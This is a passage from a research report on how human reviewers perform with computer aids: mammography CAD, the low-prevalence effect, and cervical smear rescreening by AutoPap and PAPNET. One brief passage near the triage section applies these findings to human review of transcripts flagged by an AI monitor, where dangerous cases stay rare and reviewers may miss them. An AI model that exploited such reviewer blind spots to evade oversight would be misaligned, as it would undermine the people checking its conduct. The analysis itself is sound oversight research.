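Gilbert's team measured the overlap more directly by running CAD on British mammograms from 1996 and following the women's later history. The software correctly marked 80 of the 85 cancers (94%) that the original readers had found. Of the 230 cancers that came to light later, it marked 39 (17%). Many of those later cancers were probably not visible in 1996, so not every miss was an error by the software. But the 94% figure is a poor measure of what the software could add to a radiologist's own reading, because the original readers had already found those cancers.

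Overlap can't be the whole explanation, however, because CAD also marked many cancers that radiologists had missed. Muralidhar's team cites a review of 115 missed cancers that were visible on earlier mammograms. CAD marked 73% of the 80 masses and 86% of the 35 calcifications, or 88 cancers in all. CAD would have been very valuable if radiologists had acted on all those marks.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, which reports the test with 19 Italian radiologists, helps reconcile these findings. The researchers sorted the test's 31 interval cancers by how visible each had been on the earlier mammogram. Eleven mammograms showed an abnormality that a reader could have spotted without hindsight, and CAD marked ten of these. The other 20 showed only minimal signs, and CAD marked five. In an earlier test, the same software had marked 94% of cancers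 that screening had detected. The software therefore found most visible cancers, including those that radiologists had overlooked, but missed most of the subtle ones.

With the marks, the radiologists caught more of these cancers but also recalled more normal cases, and their d′ barely changed. The last column of the table gives the sensitivity they would have reached with no gain in ability, just by lowering their threshold until they recalled 23.9% of normal cases, the rate with the marks, instead of 16.9%.

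| Cancers | Sensitivity without marks | With marks | Expected from a lower threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible (11) | 50.2% | 62.6% | 60% |
| Minimal signs (20) | 22.3% | 30.7% | 30% |
| All 31 | 32.2% | 42.1% | 42% |

The radiologists would have achieved nearly all of the improvement by recalling more people. There may be a small real gain for the clearly visible cancers, but there were only eleven, so it could easily be chance.

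The design of the test also favoured extra recalls. Each radiologist read the set without CAD and then again with printed marks one or two weeks later. Recalls from the first reading stood, and a new recall counted if the software had marked the case, as it had for 82% of the normal ones. The radiologists therefore had two chances to recall most healthy women, and some of the rise in recalls would probably have happened without the marks. When the researchers paired up the unaided readings and counted a recall by either radiologist, sensitivity was 46.1% and the recall rate was 26.1%, a trade-off similar to the one with CAD.

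The Italian team estimated what its results would mean for real screening. The Florence screening programme, which had supplied the mammograms, caught about 75 of every 100 cancers and missed 25. Earlier reviews suggested that roughly 12% of missed cancers were clearly visible on the mammogram, 26% showed minimal signs, and the remaining 62% could not be seen. Applying the gains in the table to the 25 missed cancers gives 25 × (0.119 × 0.124 + 0.261 × 0.084), or about 0.9 of a cancer. CAD would therefore raise sensitivity from 75% to about 76%. This is a serious limit on any aid that marks places on the image, because most of the missed cancers were not visible there.

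Other studies also found little sign that CAD made radiologists better at telling cancers from normal tissue. Nishikawa's team used a score that gives readers credit for locating a cancer as well as for suspecting it. The score rose from 0.641 to 0.659 with CAD, and the confidence interval for the change just included zero. In the test by Cole's team, the area under the curve was 0.71 without the marks and 0.72 with them. Lehman's team compared groups of women in ordinary clinics and found that a similar measure was lower with CAD, at 0.84 against 0.88, though this could reflect differences between the groups.

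### Marks that all look alike

CAD software scores every suspicious place and marks those that score above a threshold. On the simplest systems, all the marks look the same, so a radiologist can't tell a place that barely passed from one the software rated as almost certainly cancer. Showing the score might help radiologists choose which marks to take seriously.

Some manufacturers did try to convey the score. The system in Gilbert's study drew a larger mark where it calculated a higher probability of cancer, and the researchers compared mark size with the readers' decisions. The table gives the share of cases that readers recalled. For cancers, it includes only marks in the right place.

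| Type and size of mark | Normal cases recalled | Cancers recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Calcifications, small | 3% (2 of 72) | 79% (11 of 14) |
| Calcifications, large | 45% (5 of 11) | 68% (13 of 19) |
| Masses, small | 5% (14 of 275) | 71% (17 of 24) |
| Masses, large | 10% (19 of 197) | 94% (49 of 52) |

Readers recalled more of the cancers with large mass marks, but they also recalled more of the normal cases with large marks of either type. The size of the marks may have swayed them, or they may have already found those places suspicious. They examined each mammogram before seeing any marks, and a place that the software scores highly is likely to look suspicious to a person too. The study can't separate these explanations because nobody read the same cases with marks of equal size.

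Most experiments on this question have used volunteers without medical training. *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020) describes one in which people looked for clusters of dots of a particular colour. A simulated CAD system either outlined the clusters that passed its threshold or coloured the outlines to show how likely each cluster was to be a target. People did slightly better with the colour-coded outlines. With the plain outlines, it made no measurable difference whether the system marked few clusters or many, even though its marks were right much more often when it marked few. This is some evidence against the idea that fewer false marks alone would have made CAD effective, but targets appeared in at least a tenth of the displays, far more often than cancer appears in screening.

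Another approach is to hide the marks until the radiologist asks about a specific spot on the mammogram. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a Dutch study in which radiologists detected masses more accurately this way than with ordinary CAD marks. Each hidden mark came with a score, so the score, the hiding or both could explain the improvement. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, adds that cancers were common in the Dutch test set and that the radiologists saw some mammograms more than once.

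Du-Crow's team tried a similar system on about 40 volunteers, who searched artificial images for clusters of calcifications. Neither sensitivity (67.3% without the system and 65.7% with it) nor false alarms changed significantly. The volunteers were more likely to act on a mark if its score was high, but they asked about fewer than two places on a typical image. The median participant uncovered only 15 of the 36 correct marks. The volunteers also acted on 71% of the false marks they uncovered, compared with 93% of the correct ones.

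In a second experiment, Du-Crow's team added a score for the whole image. Volunteers spent longer on images with high scores and made more false alarms on them, but they did not find significantly more clusters. A graded output can clearly change where people spend their time and what they suspect, but it is much less certain that this leads to more correct decisions.

Kunar's own experiments also suggest that people make little use of optional help. Nineteen volunteers judged mammograms, a tenth of which contained a cancer, and could ask for the CAD marks after giving a first answer. They asked for them in 34% of cases. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false-alarm rate was 17% instead of 30%.

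### Did radiologists read first?

Radiology Today called it debatable whether CAD's shortcomings lay in the technology or its users. The FDA had told radiologists to read the images before looking at CAD's marks, and not to drop a suspicion about an area CAD hadn't marked. The review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* describes reading first as the general practice, but that description doesn't show how often radiologists did so.

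Recall rates offer a rough check on whether radiologists followed both instructions. Those who did could only add recalls after seeing the marks, yet the recall rate in Lehman's study was slightly lower with CAD. The radiologists may have ignored nearly all the marks, or some may have dropped suspicions about areas the software had not marked. Differences between the women screened with and without CAD could also have hidden a small increase.

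The Italian test is more direct evidence that radiologists sometimes break the second instruction. On cancers the software had left unmarked, they reported a suspicion in 77 of 304 readings without the printouts and in 31 with them. Some of that drop may be ordinary inconsistency between two sessions. The researchers kept the original recalls when scoring, so the published sensitivity with CAD does not reflect the drop.

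Kunar tested whether it is better to read the mammogram before seeing the computer's marks. Twenty volunteers judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer, under each of two conditions. The marks were correct for 60 of the cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20. When the volunteers gave one verdict before seeing the marks and a second afterward, they missed 21% of the cancers. When the marks appeared together with the mammogram, they missed 29%. The false-alarm rates did not differ significantly.

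The advantage of reading first came from the cancers with a mark in the wrong place. When the mark was correct, volunteers who had already given a verdict missed 11% of the cancers, compared with 6% for those who hadn't. Kunar suggests that people tend to stand by their first answer. If radiologists do the same, the FDA's rule may be one reason they dismiss so many correct marks. But the volunteers worked very fast, averaging 1.3 seconds for the first verdict and half a second for the second, so radiologists may well behave differently.

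Eye-tracking experiments have found problems with both procedures. In a 2012 study by Drew and colleagues, summarised by Kunar, people searched for a letter T among Ls, and a simulated CAD system marked likely places. Their eye movements suggested that they relied too heavily on marks that appeared together with the display. In a study by Du-Crow's team, people who expected marks after their first search seemed to treat them as a safety net, and covered less of the image in that search than people who had no CAD.

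Kunar disputes the safety-net argument because volunteers who read the images before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks immediately. But the experiment had no condition without CAD, so it can't rule out that people search less carefully when they know help is coming. Nishikawa warned that radiologists might do this in sequential studies.

### Payment for use

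Insurers paid the extra fee for CAD whether or not the marks changed the radiologist's decision. Clinics therefore had a financial reason to run the software but none to find out whether it helped. In the registries that Lehman's team used, digital mammograms read with CAD rose from 5% of all screening mammograms in 2003 to 83% in 2012, so adoption continued well after Fenton's critical 2007 study. By 2016, more than 92% of American facilities offering digital mammography had a CAD system, according to Branch and colleagues.

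In AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, Fenton attributed CAD's rapid adoption partly to Medicare's payments and partly to radiologists' concern about missing cancers. That concern could also raise recall rates, since a worried radiologist may find a mark hard to ignore. Payment is less likely to have caused the recalls, because the Italian radiologists recalled more healthy women in a test on old films, where there was no patient to bill.

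### Which causes have the best support

The burden of false marks is the explanation with the strongest evidence. Nobody disputes how many false marks there were, and radiologists rejected most correct marks in tests on cancers that the clinic had missed. The burden also explains why recalls rose but few cancers were added, because acting on a few false marks adds recalls and dismissing true ones misses cancers. However, it remains unproven that the false marks caused radiologists to dismiss the true ones.

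Overlap is the next explanation, and the measurements of it are good. The Italian estimate of less than one extra cancer in 100 shows how little CAD could add when most missed cancers were invisible or nearly so. But overlap explains only the small gain in detection, not the extra recalls.

The evidence on the form of the marks is weaker. Grading the marks changed what people did, but the gains were small or absent in the volunteer experiments, and the more encouraging Dutch result came from a design that changed two things at once. Misuse in clinics may have mattered more than the form of the marks, but too few researchers observed radiologists at work to tell. Payment ranks last as a cause of the poor results, although it explains well why American clinics kept using CAD despite them.

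## Do reviewers miss things because they are rare?

A radiologist in breast screening reads about 200 normal mammograms for every one with cancer. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which they call the prevalence effect. If the effect also occurs in clinics, radiologists miss some cancers because cancer is rare, and a test with many cancers may not predict how an AI aid will perform in ordinary screening.

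### The first experiments

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in grey-scale pictures of semitransparent, overlapping objects, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. Kunar reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Other researchers have since found this effect in much simpler searches, such as looking for a horizontal line among vertical ones.

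People do even worse with extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of those ultra-rare items, compared with 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had less practice with the rare items, which may explain part of the gap. In mammography, architectural distortion, a possible sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% of cases, so a radiologist may be good at finding cancer in general and still miss this sign.

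### A higher threshold or a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling something a target and stop searching sooner when they have found nothing. In signal detection theory, the first change is a shift in the criterion.

There is good evidence for the shift in threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, reports that earlier research consistently found this shift, with little change in people's ability to tell targets from other things.

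Eye-tracking supports the idea that people stop searching early. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports that in one experiment, most misses of rare targets happened because people ended the search before their eyes had reached the target. In many experiments, people also answer "absent" faster when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies in which radiologists never looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses.

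But stopping early can't explain everything. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that when a task mixes a common target with a rare one, people miss the rare one more often. If they were only stopping too soon, they would miss both about equally. In *No stone unturned* (2026), people rotated virtual cubes to look for a T attached to one side. They missed a larger share of the Ts when these were rare, but they spent no less time on the trials without one. This task resembles transcript review more closely than glancing at a picture does, because the searcher has to act to uncover the material.

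Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people searching for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and concluded that most misses of rare targets happen when attention drifts. If they are right, asking reviewers to flag possible errors more readily would do little good.

People who learn after each answer whether they were right tend to become stricter when targets are rare. Without feedback, this shift is often smaller or absent, and in some classification tasks it reverses and people start to accept weaker examples as members of the rare category. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on recognising blast cells (immature blood cells) in which both novices and experts became stricter only when they received feedback.

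Reviewers get lopsided feedback at work. Radiologists can learn what happened to the women they recalled, most of whom turn out to be healthy, but a missed cancer may not come to light for years. This probably leads them to set a stricter threshold for recall, though the laboratory experiments did not test this kind of feedback.

### Hasty key presses

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many of the misses in Wolfe's experiment happened because volunteers who had pressed "absent" hundreds of times pressed it again from habit and noticed the target a moment too late. They asked 20 young adults to find tools among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food, and let half of them press a key to correct their previous answer.

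| Share of pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

After corrections, the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. But the miss rate was still more than twice as high at 2% prevalence as at 50%. With only ten people in the group, a real effect could easily have gone undetected.

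Kunar and colleagues repeated the test with 24 volunteers, who looked for a known cancer that the researchers had pasted into real mammograms. Even after correcting their answers, volunteers missed 10.2% of the cancers at 2% prevalence and 0.7% at 50%. In a letter search, they missed 32.1% of targets at the lower prevalence and 15.4% at the higher. Hasty key presses therefore explain only some of the laboratory effect. They are also an unlikely cause of misses in clinics. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their volunteers answered in less than three seconds on average.

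### Tests with radiologists and cytologists

The best evidence from a clinic comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms with invented names and records, 50 of them showing a cancer, into the routine screening work of a large academic hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer in the radiologists' work from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last insertion, six of them each read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours, knowing that it was a study.

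| Measure | Routine screening (about 1% cancer) | Test session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′, by the simple calculation | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. In the test session, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine screening, and at least one of them found each of the other eight. The mammograms had CAD marks, which evidently did not prevent the misses.

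A change in threshold alone would not produce these figures. If the radiologists' ability had stayed the same while their false alarms rose from 20% to 27%, misses would have fallen only from 30% to about 23%. The rest of the drop could be due to a more thorough search in the test session, or to chance, since only one radiologist read each inserted case in routine screening.

The two settings also differed in ways other than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argued that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real, and so should miss fewer cancers in the clinic. That is reasonable, but the pace and interruptions of clinical work could make them miss more. The team could not vary prevalence alone, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half the women in their clinic had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would have required thousands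 of normal mammograms.

Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggested that about half of the cancers missed in screening might be missed because cancer is rare. This is a rough guess based on a single set of 50 cancers, which the researchers chose for the experiment and not to represent the hospital's ordinary cases.

Evans, Wolfe and others had already tested cytologists in 2011, using photographs of cervical cells. A group in Boston missed 17% of the abnormal photographs when half of all the photographs were abnormal, and 30% when only 2% or 5% were. A second group in South Wales, working with different photographs, missed 27% and 42% respectively. These cytologists judged test images at both high and low prevalence, so the difference between clinic and laboratory can't explain their results. But judging a photograph is much simpler than searching a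 whole slide. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the effect occurs in professionals, though its size in everyday screening remains uncertain.

Some radiology research appears to contradict this. In 2003, David Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence of several chest abnormalities and found almost no change in the area under the curve. But that measure can stay the same while a reviewer starts to require stronger evidence before reporting an abnormality, and so misses more. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, consistent with a shift in threshold.

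### Do computer marks restore detection?

Kunar and colleagues next added simulated CAD marks to their mammogram task. At 2% prevalence, each of 24 new volunteers judged 5,000 images, 100 of which showed a cancer. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of those 100 images and the wrong place in 20. The other 20 had no box. In later experiments, volunteers looked for several kinds of mass, some cancerous and some benign, which is closer to a radiologist's task. The table shows the results when cancers were rare. The row for all cancers and the false-alarm rates with marks are averages of the published figures, weighted by the number of images of each type.

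| Measure at 2% cancer prevalence | One known cancer | Several kinds of mass |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed, no marks in the experiment | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Missed when the box surrounded the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Missed when the box was elsewhere | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Missed when there was no box | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| All cancers missed, with marks in use | 11.5% | 9.9% |
| False alarms on normal images, no marks in the experiment | 0.2% | 13.1% |
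| False alarms on normal images, with marks in use | 2.2% | 35.9% |

In the simpler task, the marks brought no overall gain. Volunteers found more of the marked cancers, but missed unmarked ones two and a half times as often as people who had no computer help. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to people relying too much on the marks and coming to treat the absence of one as a sign that there was no cancer. If that reliance stayed the same, the software would have to mark about 69% of the cancers correctly just for people to do as well with it as without it.

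In the task with several kinds of mass, volunteers with marks missed half as many cancers as volunteers without them, but raised nearly three times as many false alarms. The radiologists in the Italian CAD test also missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms with marks. In this task, volunteers with marks did not miss more of the unmarked cancers than volunteers without marks, so the harm from a missing mark is less certain than the first experiment suggests. The comparisons with and without marks also involve different groups of people.

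### Why test sets with many cancers mislead

Researchers use enriched test sets, which contain far more cancers than real screening does, because they would otherwise need thousands of normal cases to test a reader on a few dozen cancers. The experiment by Evans and colleagues suggests that this is not safe, although Fleck and Mitroff thought their own results might make it so. The test session alone would have overstated the radiologists' sensitivity, which was 88% there but 70% for the same cancers in routine work.

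Comparing readers with and without an aid on the same enriched set avoids part of the problem, because both conditions have the same prevalence. But the aid can affect readers differently when cancers are rare. When half the images contained the known cancer, Kunar's volunteers missed 1.7% of the cancers on images without a box. At 2% prevalence they missed 25.8%, so an enriched test would have hidden almost all of the harm from missing marks.

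Reviewers can also be more willing to act on a correct mark in an enriched set than in a clinic. Nishikawa's radiologists ignored most of the correct marks in an enriched test, and they would probably have ignored even more in ordinary screening.

An enriched test can also underestimate how much an aid helps. If reviewers miss 12% of cancers in the test but 30% in practice, the aid has fewer misses to correct in the test. The bias can therefore go either way, so researchers can't remove it by subtracting a standard amount.

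A study can test whether rarity causes misses by including assessments from real screening, where cancer is rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) asked breast radiologists to read equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, first without AI and then with it. The mammograms came from ordinary screening, so the researchers also had the original radiologists' assessments, made at normal cancer prevalence.

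### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including forcing people to slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one method led people to find more rare targets. It gave them short bursts of practice with feedback, in which targets were common, but it also increased false alarms. Other researchers have used eye-tracking to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at, but this did not help.

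*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared giving practice cases in a burst with scattering them through the work. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a tenth of the ordinary displays contained a T. Some students had a burst of 50 practice displays, half of them with a T. Others had 50 scattered among the ordinary displays, all with a T. Both methods improved detection in the ordinary displays, with no significant rise in false alarms.

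However, when the students had to look for both Ts and Os, practice helped mainly with the letter that appeared more often in the practice displays. Eye-tracking suggested that practice drew their attention to items that looked like the practised target, without making them inspect more items. Practice on familiar failures may therefore do little to help reviewers catch a failure that looks different, and could even draw their attention away from it.

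Another problem is the number of known cases a clinic would have to add. The scattered displays raised the overall share with a target from 10% to 25%. To bring breast screening from 5 in 1,000 to even 10%, a clinic would have to add about 106 known cancers to every 1,000 real examinations. Evans and colleagues added far fewer, and radiologists still missed 30% of them. Adding cases at that lower rate can measure how often radiologists miss cancers, but there is little reason to expect it to prevent misses. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

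Researchers can also change what people believe about their mistakes. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports gains from misleading feedback and from greater motivation. But Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram experiment in which exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to see cancer. Employers would also have to deceive their reviewers, who might stop trusting the feedback once they found out.

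Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested ways to reduce misses on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Blast cells appeared in 20% of the unlabelled images. People missed fewer of them when the images used for feedback were a balanced mix of positive and negative cases. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and statistically correcting those probabilities improved the results further. These methods are encouraging because they don't require changing the real cases, but 20% is 40 times the prevalence of cancer in breast screening.

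### How triage changes what reviewers see

Triage changes prevalence without adding invented cases. If a machine flags 10% of 100,000 mammograms, and the flagged pile contains 450 of the 500 cancers, prevalence is 4.5% in that pile, compared with 0.5% overall.

| Pile | Mammograms | Cancers | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before triage | 100,000 | 500 | 1 in 200 |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 450 | 1 in 22 |
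| Not flagged | 90,000 | 50 | 1 in 1,800 |

Reviewers who know which cases the machine flagged should be more ready to raise an alarm on those and less ready on the rest. If their miss rate fell from 15% to 10% on flagged cases, they would find about 22 more cancers, and if it doubled to 30% on the rest, they would miss about seven more. These rates are illustrative, but they show how triage could help overall while making reviewers less likely to catch the cancers the machine missed. Those 50 unflagged cancers are probably also subtler than average, because the machine did not detect them.

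Under some proposals, people would not review the unflagged pile at all. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) examines this use of AI for mammograms with extremely low risk scores. In the example, reviewers would then see none of the 50 cancers in the unflagged pile at that screening.

Dangerous transcripts can still be rare among those that triage flags. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 80% of the dangerous ones and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Fewer than 1% of the flagged transcripts would be dangerous, which is roughly the prevalence at which Evans's radiologists missed 30% of cancers. Those radiologists were searching images, so people reading transcripts may miss more or less.

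## How did rescreening of cervical smears use the computer differently?

In the 1990s, some laboratories had a person screen every cervical smear without a machine, then used a computer to help search the smears that this person had passed as normal. When a machine sorts cases first instead, the cases it misses can go unexamined by anyone.

### A few cells among 300,000

For a cervical smear, or Pap smear, a doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix and spreads them on a glass slide. A slide holds roughly 300,000 cells, according to the trade article *Rescreening Pap smears ineffective, study says*. The screener searches them under a microscope for abnormal cells, and there may be only a few. Most abnormal results are borderline, meaning some cells look atypical but their significance is unclear. The others are mainly low-grade and high-grade lesions, and the high-grade ones are the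 most likely to become cancer.

Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that screeners at a Montreal laboratory classed about 3% of routine smears as abnormal, and that large blinded studies put the sensitivity of screening at around 80%. US federal regulations (eCFR) limit screeners to at most 100 slides a day, over no less than eight hours. At that pace, they have just under five minutes per slide.

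Rescreening can only find abnormal cells that the first screener overlooked on the slide. Some women with a lesion have a normal smear because the doctor or nurse collected no abnormal cells, and rescreening can't correct that kind of error.

### Why a random tenth finds few errors

American laboratories must rescreen at least 10% of the cases that their screeners pass as negative. They must choose these cases at random from the whole caseload, include women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer, and finish rescreening before reporting the results. A supervisor or an experienced screener does the rescreening. The first screeners should not know in advance which slides will be rescreened.

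Laboratories also use the results to evaluate their screeners. They count how many rescreened negatives turn out to be low-grade lesions or worse, compare each screener's results with the laboratory's overall figures, and reassess each screener's workload limit at least every six months. If a woman has a high-grade lesion or cancer, the laboratory must also review her negative smears from the previous five years. The 10% rule still applies now that many women first have a test for HPV, the virus that causes cervical cancer. CAP Today reports that the rescreened 10% should include negative smears from women who tested positive for HPV.

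Rescreening a random tenth of the negative slides leaves about 90% of the missed cases unexamined, and nearly all the rescreened slides are normal. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists the results of many rescreening studies. In one, an independent laboratory rescreened at least a million randomly chosen negatives over 15 years, and only about 0.3% to 0.7% were borderline or worse. At a university laboratory, the figure was 0.2% of 2,124 slides.

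These percentages are easy to confuse with the miss rate. If a laboratory passes 100,000 smears as negative and 200 of them are abnormal, 0.2% of its negatives are wrong. But if its screeners caught another 800 abnormal smears, they missed 200 of 1,000, or 20%. According to the CDC, published "false-negative rates" range from less than 1% to 93%, partly because some researchers reported the first kind of percentage and others the second.

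The second person also overlooks many errors. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false-negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a clinical trial. They estimated that routine rescreening missed 73% of the errors left after the first screening, more than three times the first screening's miss rate. It found 11 errors and reduced the laboratories' overall miss rate by less than one percentage point. The prevalence effect may partly explain this, since people who rescreen negatives expect nearly every slide to be normal. Another possible reason is that a trained person has already overlooked the remaining errors.

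### AutoPap 300 QC: a score decides which slides go back

AutoPap 300 QC, a machine made by the American company NeoPath, kept the second examination by a person but chose the slides by score instead of at random. It worked in four steps:

1. A screener examined every smear under the microscope and reported any abnormality as usual.
2. AutoPap analysed the smears that the screener had passed as normal and gave each one a score for how likely it was to be abnormal.
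3. The laboratory took the slides with the highest scores, about a tenth of the total or more.
4. A second person rescreened those slides and decided whether the first verdict was wrong.

The FDA's *Neopath, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the AutoPap 300 QC System* (1996) restricted the machine to smears that a screener had already classified as normal and satisfactory. Laboratories still had to rescreen smears from high-risk women separately.

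Patten, Lee and colleagues (1997), in *The AutoPap 300 QC System multicenter clinical trials*, tested AutoPap on 14,914 negative smears at six centres. Screeners re-examined all of them, so the researchers could see which missed cases AutoPap would have selected. The highest-scoring tenth contained 35% of all missed cases and 52% of missed lesions that were low-grade or worse, whereas a random tenth would contain about 10% of each.

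A second person would still have to recognise those cases, so the laboratory would catch fewer than 35% of its misses. The trial also could not count abnormal smears that both the first screener and the rescreener overlooked. Patten worked for NeoPath.

Patten and colleagues also ran AutoPap on smears already known to be abnormal. About 81% of the high-grade lesions and 54–57% of the low-grade ones fell in its top tenth of scores. Missed lesions are mostly low-grade, so the 52% in the main trial suggests that AutoPap picked out lesions that screeners had missed almost as well as those they had found. CAD did much worse on this comparison in Gilbert's study, partly because many of the cancers that readers had missed were probably invisible on the mammogram. Every missed case in the AutoPap trial had abnormal cells that a second person could see.

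*Improved quality-control detection of false-negative Pap smears* (Marshall, 1999) describes six months of ordinary AutoPap use at one laboratory. Screeners passed 31,240 smears as negative, and the laboratory rescreened 7,965 of them because of their AutoPap score or the woman's risk. Of these, 353 were abnormal, including 59 low-grade and 13 high-grade lesions. Allowing for differences in volume, the laboratory found 2.3 times as many missed borderline cases, 2.8 times as many low-grade lesions and 5.6 times as many high-grade lesions as in the previous year, when it chose slides at random or because of risk.

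However, the laboratory was now rescreening about a quarter of its negatives. If it had rescreened little more than a tenth the year before, and the adjustment accounted only for the number of smears received, the extra rescreening could explain most of the gain in borderline and low-grade cases. It would not fully explain the gain in high-grade lesions, but there were only 13 of them.

The trial that Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur analysed compared the two kinds of rescreening more directly. Rescreening with AutoPap found 80 errors and missed 34%, whereas routine rescreening found 11 and missed 73%. AutoPap rescreening lowered the overall miss rate by 5.7 percentage points, more than a quarter of the laboratories' misses. For lesions that were low-grade or worse, AutoPap rescreening missed 58.8% and manual rescreening missed all, but the numbers were small.

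### A worked example

In an illustrative example, a laboratory passes 100,000 smears as negative, including 200 missed cases. It rescreens 10,000 of the smears, and the second person recognises 70% of the missed cases among them.

| How the laboratory chooses the 10,000 slides | Missed cases among them | Found by the second person |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 14 |
| By a machine that puts 35% of missed cases in its top tenth | 70 | 49 |
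| By a machine that puts 50% of missed cases in its top tenth | 100 | 70 |

People examine the same number of slides in each case. With the better machine they find five times as many errors as with random selection, but 130 of the 200 missed cases are still reported as normal. The machine fails to select 100 of those, and the second person misses the other 30.

A recognition rate of 70% is high for ordinary rescreening. If the second person recognised only 27%, as in the trial with 25,124 slides, they would find about five missed cases in a random tenth of the slides and 27 in the tenth selected by the better machine, which is still a ratio of five to one.

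The ratio could be higher if the second person recognises more of the missed cases in the tenth of slides the machine selects. One in 100 of those slides is a missed case, compared with one in 500 in a random tenth, which should weaken the prevalence effect. The abnormal cells may also be easier to see on slides with high scores. Either could help explain why rescreeners in the trial missed 34% of errors with AutoPap but 73% without it.

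### PAPNET: pictures of the most suspicious cells

PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems of New York, pointed to cells instead of selecting whole slides. Farnsworth, Chambers and Goldschmidt (1996), in *Evaluation of the PAPNET system in a general pathology service*, describe its use at their laboratory in Sydney. The laboratory sent its slides to Hong Kong, where an automated microscope scanned them and a neural network selected the 128 most suspicious images from each. A screener in Sydney looked at these images on a monitor. If any seemed abnormal, the screener checked those cells under the microscope, and rescreened the whole slide if they still looked suspicious.

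Farnsworth's team used PAPNET on all 54,658 smears that screeners had passed as normal over about eight months. The team reclassified 266 as abnormal (32 borderline, 217 low-grade and 17 high-grade), which increased the number of abnormal smears the laboratory found by 7%. Tissue samples later confirmed 22 high-grade lesions among the women whose smears were reclassified, including seven in women whose smears had seemed less serious. Of the 52 women with tissue results, eight had no lesion.

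To find those 266 smears, the screeners looked at about seven million images, nearly all of which showed nothing important. CAD also produced thousands of false marks for each extra cancer, but PAPNET displayed 128 images for every slide, normal or not, so an image did not signal that the slide was abnormal. If a screener mistook a normal image for an abnormal one, the usual result was another look through the microscope, not further tests for a healthy woman. The screeners could also review about 126 slides a day with PAPNET, compared with 42 by ordinary screening.

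The Sydney team did not have people rescreen the same slides without PAPNET, so a second person might have found some of the 266 anyway. Halford (1997), in *Quality assurance in cervical cytology screening*, compared PAPNET with rapid rescreening, in which a person looks over each slide quickly, using 1,000 smears that a laboratory had passed as negative and 20 abnormal ones that researchers had chosen for their difficulty. PAPNET identified 19 of the 20, and rapid rescreening found nine. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the detection rates for such difficult cases may not apply to the errors a laboratory normally makes.

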